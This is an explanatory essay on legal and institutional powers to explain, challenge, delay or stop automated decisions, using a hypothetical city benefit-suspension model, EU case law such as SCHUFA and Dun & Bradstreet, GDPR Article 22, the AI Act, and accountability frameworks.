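# Who can explain, challenge, delay or stop an automated decision

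## How an automated decision is made and who takes part

In an automated decision, software produces or largely determines the outcome for a person or an organisation. Banks refuse loans this way, delivery platforms suspend couriers, and public authorities grant, cut and reclaim benefits. Some of this software only applies fixed rules. Much of it now contains a statistical model that its builder has fitted to past cases and that makes a prediction from the facts of a new case.

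Four powers over an automated decision matter to the affected person, meaning the person the decision is about. Explaining a decision means giving an account of how it was reached and which facts it was based on. Challenging it means demanding, with grounds, that someone change or withdraw it. Delaying it means imposing a hold, a period during which the decision does not take effect. Stopping means halting the system itself, or its use for a whole class of decisions. One party rarely holds all four powers, because different parties control different steps between a person's data and the outcome.

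### One suspension, from record to correction

In this hypothetical example, a city pays housing benefit to tenants on low incomes. It buys a model that predicts whether the city is paying each recipient too much, and it suspends the benefit when the prediction is high enough. The system suspends 400 people per working day, and 10% of the suspensions are wrong, meaning the tenant was entitled to the money. That comes to 40 wrong suspensions a day, or 200 in a five-day week. The 10% is a share of suspensions, so it doesn't measure how many real overpayments the model misses.

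One of the 40 is a part-time worker who receives three months' back pay in March. Her employer reports the sum to the tax authority as March income, and the tax authority passes the record to the city. The employer and the tax authority, as data suppliers, control what the record contains but have no part in the benefit decision. The record is accurate about when she received the money. The error occurs when the city's system treats the lump sum as a monthly wage.

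Overnight the model converts the record, along with her rent and household size, into a score of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The provider, the firm that builds and supplies the AI system, chose the past cases used to fit the model and the facts that count as inputs. The score has an effect only if it meets a threshold, which the city has set at 0.80. The city chooses the threshold because it is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support its decisions, though a deployer may simply keep the provider's default. A threshold of 0.70 would catch more overpayments but also wrongly suspend more people, so setting it is a policy choice, even if it looks like a technical one.

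At a score of 0.86, the city's payment software cancels the next transfer and the city sends the tenant a letter. If the letter goes by ordinary post, she may see that the payment is missing from her bank account before it arrives. She objects, and a reviewer, a person who examines a single decision and can change it, looks at her payslips and restores the payment. If the reviewer had refused, she could have gone to court or complained to a regulator such as the data protection authority. But the correction may apply only to her file. Unless someone also changes how the system handles back pay, the same record can trigger a second suspension in April.

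Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, strictly separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. These are their own working terms, but they fit this case well. The score of 0.86 is a prediction. Putting the tenant's name on a caseworker's list would have been a recommendation. The decision is made when the score meets the threshold, and cancelling the transfer is the execution. They also propose an auditable record covering the source data, each later step, the effect and the feedback. Without a record like this, the city may know that it suspended the tenant but be unable to reconstruct which fact pushed the score to the threshold.

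Each party's reach in the constructed example is limited:

| Party | What it can change | What lies beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier (employer, tax authority) | The record | The score and the suspension |
| Provider (software firm) | The model, its inputs, its documentation | The tenant's legal entitlement |
| Deployer (the city) | The threshold, the payment, the notice, whether to use the system at all | The inside of the model, unless the contract gives access |
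| Reviewer (a caseworker) | One suspension | The threshold and the other 399 cases |
| Regulator (data protection authority) | Whether and how the city may go on processing the data | The award of benefit |
| Court | The validity of a decision that someone brings before it | Cases that nobody brings |

The reviewer works at the decision level, on one person's case. Whoever resets the threshold or switches the model off works at the system level, on the software that handles all cases. Forty successful objections would correct forty cases but leave in place the cause of similar errors the next day. Halting the system would prevent new suspensions, but would not by itself pay anyone whose money had already stopped.

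### When a score is already the decision

In the constructed city, nobody looks at a case before the money stops, so the decision is fully automated. The city could instead send all 400 cases to caseworkers who see the score and then decide, which would make the decisions human-assisted. This distinction matters in EU law because its strictest rule covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by placing an employee between the score and the outcome, but whether that works depends on how much real influence the employee has. It might also divide the work between two firms, one that only calculates and one that only decides, to avoid the rule.

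In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on an arrangement in which one company calculates a score and another uses it to make a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will meet payment obligations and supplies the score to banks and other businesses. A bank had refused someone a loan based on such a score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

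The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court was worried that protection would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could then question a bank that did not know how the score was calculated, while the bureau that did know would not have to answer under the rules on automated decisions.

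Not every score counts as a decision under the ruling. A lender that weighs the score against other evidence, and often departs from it, would probably fall outside the ruling, though the Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. In the constructed example, the software firm would be taking automated decisions on the Court's reasoning if it kept its own database and sold scores to many cities, much as SCHUFA does to banks, and the cities suspended nearly everyone above the threshold. The judgment concerned contracts, so applying it to a public benefit is an inference. If the firm only runs the model on the city's instructions, data protection law generally holds the city responsible for both the score and the suspension.

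### What Article 22 prohibits, permits and guarantees

The SCHUFA case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Companies and other organisations do not have this right. The Court read the article as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody objects, although the wording suggests a right that a person must invoke. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, likewise describes the present law as a general ban with exceptions.

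An organisation may fully automate the decision under three exceptions: if automation is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least guarantee that the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, are subject to tighter conditions.

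A housing benefit suspension clearly has legal effects. The hypothetical city has no contract with the tenant that would require automation, and consent from someone who depends on the payment would hardly be free. The city would therefore have to rely on a statute. Article 22 guarantees minimum safeguards only under the contract and consent exceptions. For decisions under a statute, it requires only that the statute itself lay down suitable safeguards, so what the tenant can demand of the city depends heavily on the national statute.

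As of December 2026, Article 22 of the GDPR is unchanged, though a proposal to amend it is under negotiation. The European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Under the Commission's version, a decision may rest solely on automated processing where one of the three conditions holds. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Since the three conditions stay the same, the two versions would allow many of the same decisions. Whether the rule is framed as a prohibition or a permission still matters in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

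The Commission's change to the contract exception may matter more in practice. It would have let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if the decision could be made another way. A human could make almost any lending decision, so lenders have little room to use the exception under a strict reading of "necessary", and would have had much more under the Commission's wording.

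The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have backed away from the new structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted in March that the Council's first compromise seemed to have dropped it. The compromise text of 21 May, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), puts the right not to be subject to such decisions back at the start of the article and keeps the exceptions and the guaranteed minimum. It appears to keep some of the looser contract test, at least in its explanatory recitals. Under these, the fact that a human could make the decision would not rule out automation, and an organisation should use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. A note of 11 June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), records no further change to the article.

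The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, written for a privacy professionals' association, covers personal data, AI training and cookies and mentions no change to Article 22. In June, the news service MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that a joint draft from two Parliament committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed. The Parliament's position is due in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two institutions can start negotiating only then. Any line can still change until they agree, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out. On the texts so far, the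 prohibition looks likely to survive, but the contract exception may still change.

### How the AI Act divides the work

The GDPR regulates what organisations do with personal data, while the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems as products and how organisations use them. The Act bans a few practices, imposes transparency duties on some systems, and covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems in listed fields, including recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential public benefits. Others are parts of products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and toys. The constructed city's model is in the first group because the list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits.

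The provider has most of the duties before the system reaches a customer. It must manage risks, control the quality of its training data, write the technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and show that the system conforms to the Act. It must also design the system so that humans can oversee it, and explain the system's limits in the instructions for use. After the sale, it must monitor the system's performance and correct or withdraw the system if it falls short.

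The deployer must follow those instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system in the ways the provider's design allows. It must check that the input data under its control suit the purpose, keep the logs, and tell people that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A public body must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. In some cases the deployer must also give the affected person an explanation.

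The tenant's back pay shows that responsibility can be hard to divide between the provider and the city. The provider arguably should have tested the model on irregular incomes and warned of the weakness. The city arguably should have noticed that its income feed mixes wages with lump sums. Each could say the other was responsible, and the tenant has no way to tell which is right. A city could also take on the provider's duties, as it would if it bought a general document-analysis tool and turned it into a system for suspending benefits.

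None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those in products. The AI part of the omnibus, which moved much faster than the data part, pushed these dates back to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the provisional deal to 7 May 2026, the Council's adoption to 29 June and entry into force to 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines. For almost another year, the constructed city could therefore run its system without the Act's high-risk duties binding it or its supplier. A tenant who wanted to contest a suspension would have to rely mainly on the GDPR and on national benefits and administrative law.

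## What it takes to hold a power over a decision

Holding a power over a decision takes both legal authority and the practical means to use it. The constructed city could authorize its head of benefits, in its policy, to stop the suspension system, but she might be unable to do so because she has no access to the software or hears of a problem only after the overnight run. Even if she could stop it, she might not, so it also helps if someone can demand an answer from a holder who fails to act.

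### Answering to a body that can act

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify their conduct. The forum, such as a court, parliament or audit office, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the everyday use of "accountability" for almost any virtue in government, and an observer can check whether a given relationship meets it.

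Scholars disagreed about whether the definition should include consequences. Some thought reporting and debate were enough, but Bovens included consequences because an actor who risks nothing is only volunteering information. The forum does not have to punish anyone, as long as it could. The consequences can also come from outside the forum. In many countries an ombudsman cannot impose penalties but still gets people redress, partly because parliament can put pressure on the minister.

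Suppose the constructed city publishes its number of suspensions every month. Bovens would call this transparency, which helps accountability but is not enough for it, because no particular body has to examine the figures. If the head of benefits must also appear before a council committee that can question her and cut her budget, she is accountable. Bovens counts a veto among the possible consequences too, so a court that annuls a suspension is a forum and also holds a power over the decision. Most forums, though, review conduct after the fact. If a tenant misses the rent in April because of a suspension, the committee's questions in May come too late to prevent it, so the city needs a way to intervene as well as a way to hold its officials to account.

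### Claims, duties and legal powers

A "right to contest" a decision could mean that a tenant may send a letter, that someone must read it, or that someone must pay her. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) separated such meanings by breaking rights down into basic parts. Under the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, one person has a claim that another do something if and only if the other owes them a duty to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer has a duty to pay them. A legal power is the ability to change someone's legal position. A ship's captain who orders a sailor to scrub the deck creates a duty the sailor did not have before. If nobody has the power to change a person's position in some respect, that person has an immunity.

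In the constructed example, the tenant whose back pay led to a suspension may have a claim to an explanation, which gives the city a duty to provide one. But an explanation would not lift the suspension. Her objection is a limited legal power. If the statute obliges the city to consider objections, sending one places a new duty on the city. Only the reviewer or a court has the legal power to restore the payment. If the statute also prevents the city from cutting her benefit until it has settled the objection, she has an immunity for that period, which may be worth more to her than the explanation.

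The minimum safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR look weaker when read this way. The rights to obtain human intervention and express a view entitle a person to the organisation's attention, and the right to contest the decision lets her start a process. As the article is worded, none of these rights gives her control over how the process ends.

Hohfeld's scheme covers only legal positions. When the head of benefits orders an engineer to switch the system off, the engineer acquires a duty to do so. If he is asleep, he still has that duty, but the software keeps running.

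### Perez's four questions about stopping

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, works on this gap between legal authority and what happens in practice. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that a "kill switch" is only a device, and that stopping a dangerous system also depends on rules and institutions. His framework asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping:

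- What can someone technically interrupt, at what point, how quickly, and with what harm from the interruption itself?
- Who has the authority to stop what, under which conditions, and against whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop?

What it takes to stop a machine or process varies greatly between technologies. Anyone may stop an escalator, the danger is visible, and stopping is usually safe. A running chemical plant keeps heat and pressure under control, so stopping it abruptly can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, using thresholds that technical standards and licences set in advance. On a railway, a passenger can raise the alarm, but a driver and controllers have to fit the stop into the surrounding traffic.

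Perez designed the questions for stopping, but they also work, with some strain, for the other powers. In the constructed city the answers could be:

| Question | Explaining | Challenging | Delaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is technically possible? | Retrieving the record, score and threshold for one case | Changing one outcome in the payment software | Keeping a suspension from reaching the payment software |
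| Who has authority? | An official who may disclose the file | The tenant to object, the reviewer to change the outcome | A duty officer or a court |
| What evidence is enough? | None beyond the decision itself | A ground, such as a payslip | An open objection, before anyone has proved an error |
| Whose knowledge counts? | That of staff who can read the logs | The tenant's, alongside the official record | The tenant's, on what a missed payment would do to her |

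Delaying a decision works like stopping one, because a hold is a stop for one person's case. For a challenge, the most important question may be whose knowledge counts. The tenant knows that the large sum in March was back pay, but the official record shows only March income. If the reviewer may consult only the record, the tenant's objection will fail even though the reviewer has the authority and the software to help her.

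Of the four powers, explaining fits Perez's questions least well, because it doesn't interrupt the decision and is more a duty than a power. The questions about authority and evidence guard against unjustified action as well as inaction, but the main danger here is that the official never gives the explanation, so what they mainly need is a deadline.

### When authority, access and knowledge are split

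Perez argues that with AI agents, the party with authority to halt a system may lack the technical means, the party who sees the danger may have neither authority nor means, and the party that profits may not want to stop. The same split can occur in an ordinary benefits office, as several variations on the constructed city show.

In one case, a city's policy names the head of benefits as the person who can stop the system, but the model runs on the provider's servers and she has no account there. If it takes her three working days to persuade the provider to act, the system suspends another 1,200 people, about 120 of them wrongly at the usual error rate. She could prevent this without access to the model if the city's own payment software had a switch to stop the scores from cancelling transfers. She or her deputy could operate it.

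In another, an engineer notices at night that a faulty data feed has doubled everyone's recorded income. He could disable the job with one command, but nobody has authorised him to, and if he is wrong he will have overruled the city's policy on his own, so he will probably send an email instead. American oil refineries had a similar problem. Federal law assigned emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", as Perez recounts, and the worker best placed to see a hazard had only a right to refuse dangerous work. After a fire in 2012 at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The city could let any caseworker or engineer recommend a stop and require the head of benefits to reply within hours. It could also let the engineer on duty order a stop until morning for a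 few clearly defined faults.

In a third city, a committee that meets monthly has the power to stop the system. The committee may have more expertise and legitimacy than any single official, but its meetings are 20 working days apart, so the system can suspend 8,000 people, 800 of them wrongly, before the members can discuss a problem. The committee could sensibly set the threshold, approve a restart and question the head of benefits, acting as a forum in Bovens's sense. To stop the system promptly, it would need to let its chair act alone between meetings.

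The provider is harder to deal with. It knows the model best and could switch it off in minutes, but its duties to the city come mostly from their contract. If the contract doesn't mention logs or emergency pauses, the provider can refuse both or charge for them. If it does and the provider still refuses, the city can sue, but that is unlikely to help before the next overnight run. The tenant has no contract with the provider and ordinarily couldn't enforce the city's. The city therefore has to settle access before it signs if a power depends on the provider, and preferably keep its own off switch.

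### A stop button that nobody pressed

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Every escalator in the system has a red button labelled "STOP" at the top and bottom, which anyone may press in an emergency, according to a transit authority statement in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*. About 12 people walked past before someone called 911 roughly 18 minutes later, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Perez writes that two riders briefly pulled at him. No rider pressed the button, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

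All of Perez's questions had good answers that morning. The button worked, everyone present had authority to use it, the danger was visible, and recognising it took no expertise. Some riders may not have noticed the button or known that they were allowed to press it, and others may have assumed that someone else would act. Training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Perez cites a 2017 study by the Flight Safety Foundation in which pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required them to do so every time.

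When everyone has a power, it may be nobody's job to use it, and nobody may be able to say afterwards who should have acted. But reserving the button for staff would have been worse, because they took more than 20 minutes to arrive. It makes more sense to let anyone use the power, give one person the duty to use it, and make sure everyone else knows they are allowed to.

Publicizing emergency stop buttons also has risks. An abrupt stop can throw riders off balance, so Washington's transit authority, fearing pranks, at first avoided drawing attention to its buttons. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. Boston's authority responded to McCluskey's death with a campaign urging riders to press the button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, Perez notes, someone stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis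 Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider just ahead pressed the button and that the only injury was to a hand. One later accident can't show that the campaign made the difference, but the quick stop is what we would expect if the riders in February hadn't known they could stop the escalator.

### Blame without control

On the escalator, many people had control and nobody had responsibility. Automated systems often produce the reverse, with blame falling on a person who had little control over what happened. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight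 447 in 2009. Much of the blame went to control-room staff and pilots, even though the design of the controls and the automation had shaped what they could see and do.

The constructed city could easily create such a crumple zone. If ten caseworkers had to confirm all 400 daily suspensions, each would have 40 cases a day and about 11 minutes per case. By signing, they would become answerable for the errors of a model they cannot inspect.

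Officials can also blame the software, and then nobody has to answer for the decision. Brookings' *Why AI is just automation* describes a points formula that Stanford's hospital system used in early 2021 to allocate scarce COVID-19 vaccines. The formula ranked resident doctors behind senior staff who were working from home, and put only five of the 1,300 residents in the first group. When people objected, a review added two more. The essay's author, Joshua Kroll, argues that blaming the formula hides the people who wrote the rules or agreed to use them.

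Companies can shift blame onto each other in a similar way. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that the companies that develop AI systems have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to those who deploy them. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and they are not in the best position to spot risks. The committee held ten hearings and received over 70 written submissions, but this testimony does not measure how often contracts shift liability this way.

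*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the committee wants every company in the supply chain of a high-risk system to have a duty of due diligence that depends on its role and the seriousness of the risk. The committee also wants an independent regulator that can take systems off the market. The government had two months to reply, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

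In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English lawyers, took the more relaxed view that existing law can already resolve most disputes about liability for AI, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms further down the chain that they could not foresee. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* points out that the taskforce's statement is not law, though English judges have adopted some of its earlier statements. The two bodies disagree less than it seems, because the taskforce asked whether courts can find someone liable, while the committee was concerned with whether that is the right party. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability. A small council that signs a large supplier's standard terms could then bear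 most of the liability, which is the outcome the committee objects to.

### What a framework has to write down

The failures above suggest eight entries that a governance framework should fill in for each power. These include a holder and a deputy, because a power that belongs to everyone may go unused and a single official will sometimes be on holiday. The framework should also state the level at which the power applies, since a reviewer who can restore one payment cannot switch off the model. The trigger and the access to evidence come from Perez's questions. A time limit prevents the framework from relying on a monthly committee for emergency stops. The default state specifies what happens to the affected person in the meantime, just as operators must leave a chemical plant in a safe condition.

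The last two entries concern what happens afterwards. Someone other than the holder should review how the holder used the power and the occasions when they didn't use it. Someone must also decide on the restart, and Perez finds that the AI Act doesn't specify the conditions for resuming operation.

The constructed city might fill in the entries like this:

| Field | Explain | Challenge | Delay | Stop |
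|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder (deputy) | Casework manager (second manager) | Tenant objects; appeals reviewer decides (second reviewer) | Duty officer (next on the rota) | Head of benefits (payments manager) |
| Level | One decision | One decision | One decision or one night's batch | Whole system |
| Trigger | Every suspension, without a request | An objection with a ground | An open objection or a suspected data fault | A confirmed data fault, or more reversals than a preset limit |
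| Evidence access | Source record, score, threshold | The same file, plus whatever the tenant sends | Payment queue, open objections | Daily totals, reversals, system logs |
| Time limit | In the suspension letter | Ten working days | Before the next payment run | Before the next overnight run |
| Default state | No reasons, no suspension | Payment continues | Payment continues | No new suspensions; staff recheck recent ones |
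| Review of its use | Monthly audit of sample letters | Court | Weekly check of refused and expired holds | Council committee at its next meeting |
| Restart | New letter if the reasons change | New suspension only on new facts | Suspension takes effect if the reviewer confirms it | Chief auditor approves after a test on past cases |

Some of these entries cost money. Nine in ten of the city's suspensions are right, so if payments continue during an objection, the city will pay some people who are not entitled and may struggle to recover the money. Other entries need an engineer's help, such as giving the duty officer access to the payment queue. If the city names a holder but cannot provide the evidence and access that person needs to use the power, naming them mostly determines who gets blamed.

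### How three existing frameworks name a holder

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, issued in 2019 for federal departments, sets stricter requirements for systems with greater impact. A department completes a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels, from brief and reversible effects at level I to irreversible ones at level IV. The software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. A level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior civil servant, and a level IV system from the Treasury Board. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible by default for most of the remaining duties, such as telling people how they can challenge a decision.

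The directive thus names the holders of each power by office, and it is more specific about who may start a system than about who may halt it. The requirements also depend on the system's impact level, which can be hard to set. The directive does not apply to cities, but the constructed suspension illustrates the problem. A missed rent payment is easy to reverse within a week and much harder after an eviction. Officials who assume that the city corrects errors quickly could place the system at level II, where no human has to look at a case before the money stops.

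Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. On a fair reading, this would disqualify the engineer who lacks authority, and probably the head of benefits who has no access. The article lets the organisation choose the people, sets no time limit and requires no deputy. The organisation also has a separate duty to suspend use of a risky system, which, like the oversight duty, doesn't apply yet. Perez observes that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence.

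The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime goes furthest in making a named person answerable. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Regulators must approve the people in a firm's most senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This is close to Bovens's definition of accountability, with the regulator as the forum and fines or bans as consequences. The "reasonable steps" test also gives managers some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone, because they are judged on what they could have done.

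The regime also covers problems with suppliers. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised a supplier during the bank's failed IT migration in 2018. But the penalty came five years after the failure, and the regime gives customers no power over a decision. Someone whose loan application a bank's model rejects still has to complain to the bank and then, if that fails, to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

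## Explaining a decision: who owes the reasons and who has the evidence

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. According to the bank's file, she earns €2,000 a month and pays €880 of it towards existing debts, which makes her ratio 44%. The bank's limit is 40%.

When she asks why, the bank could describe its system, which divides each applicant's monthly debt payments by their monthly income and refuses everyone above 40%. It could instead explain her outcome by telling her that it used debt payments of €880 and an income of €2,000. Or it could justify the refusal by pointing out that the law requires it to check whether borrowers can repay and that people above 40% often can't. If she really earns €2,250, her ratio is 39% and the bank should have accepted her, but she will discover the error only if she sees the income figure it used. If she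 has paid her debts on time for years and thinks the limit is too strict, she needs the justification.

For a rule this simple, anyone who knows the system and the inputs can work out the outcome. That is much harder with a model that combines hundreds of inputs. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) gives the example of a model that puts half its weight on income, on average across all applicants, although credit history decides one applicant's case. An accurate description of the average would mislead that applicant about why she was refused.

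Engineers have tools for explaining single outcomes of such models. Some assign each input a share of the result, such as 40% of a refusal to the applicant's age. A popular tool called LIME builds a simpler model that approximates the complicated one for cases close to the one being explained. These explanations don't always match the original model, and they can be hard to use. Górski cites earlier research in which lawyers saw text with the most influential fragments highlighted and were unsure how to interpret them. Borrowers would probably find a list of weights no easier to interpret.

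Górski concludes that the right to an explanation in EU law should include a justification: the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them. We expect the same from a judge, without asking how her brain produced the decision. But a justification can be sound and still be unrelated to how the software reached the outcome. For example, the bank could cite its 40% limit to defend a refusal that was actually based on the applicant's postcode. The applicant therefore also needs an explanation of how the model produced the outcome, so that she can check it against the bank's justification.

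### The dispute over the GDPR

The articles of the GDPR require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, along with its significance and envisaged consequences. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties by itself.

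Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" is only a right to be informed about how the system works in general. Legislators had considered putting a right to an explanation in the binding text but left it in the preamble. Two of the three articles that contain the phrase apply when an organisation collects the data, before there is any decision to explain. The third, Article 15, lets people request information later, but it uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to future effects rather than a decision already made.

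Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it and, at a minimum, must enable her to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining the system could be separated so neatly from explaining the outcome, since a full account of a system's logic often lets people work out the result for given inputs, as it does with the debt-to-income rule.

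Wachter and her co-authors made a good point about the timing of the first two articles, but it applies less strongly to Article 15, because a person can make a request after the decision. National courts were cautious. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the weights that applied across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position.

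### What the Court of Justice decided

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the dispute in favour of the broader reading. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019.

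The agency then gave her nothing more, and the Vienna city council, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that she had already received enough information. She had received a statement that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" and a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. Article 15 therefore gives them a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The organisation must concisely and intelligibly describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used. It must do this even if the calculation is complex. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it had sent CK, it had to explain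 the difference.

An expert in the Vienna proceedings had said that CK should receive the mathematical formula, among other things. The Court held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would meet the standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A customer given a page of coefficients may still not know whether she was refused the contract because of her address or her age. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

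An organisation that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. The organisation can no longer withhold the material on its own judgment. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

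This right is strong in law, but CK waited more than five years from the 2019 ruling to the Court's judgment in a dispute about €10 a month, and her case then had to go back to Vienna. The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The tenant in the constructed housing benefit example could use it, because Article 15 applies whichever exception the city relies on. Article 22's guaranteed minimum may not cover her, since the city acts under a statute. National law can restrict the right to an explanation under certain conditions. She would also have to ask for the explanation, and the GDPR normally gives the city a month to answer, by which time she could have missed a rent payment.

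### Article 86 and American refusal notices

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

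Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 also covers decisions a human makes with the help of a score. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Górski argues that it doesn't apply to consumer credit, because the Consumer Credit Directive has its own rule. The same reasoning may exclude fully automated decisions, now that the Court has found a right to an explanation in the GDPR. If so, Article 86 would matter most when a caseworker decides after seeing a score.

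It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the AI omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III to December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, so a tenant could argue that she has had the right to an explanation since then. The city could reply that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so there is not yet any high-risk system for the article to cover. Until a court decides, a cautious deployer would answer a request for an explanation.

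In the United States, lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. It must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

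| Rule | Decisions covered | Who owes the reasons | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Fully automated, with significant effects | The organisation responsible for the processing | The procedure and principles applied to their data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments involving automated processing of personal data | The lender | The logic and risks, and their effect on the decision |
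| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on a listed high-risk system, even if a human decides | The deployer | The system's role and the decision's main elements |
| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit, automated or not | The lender | The specific principal reasons |

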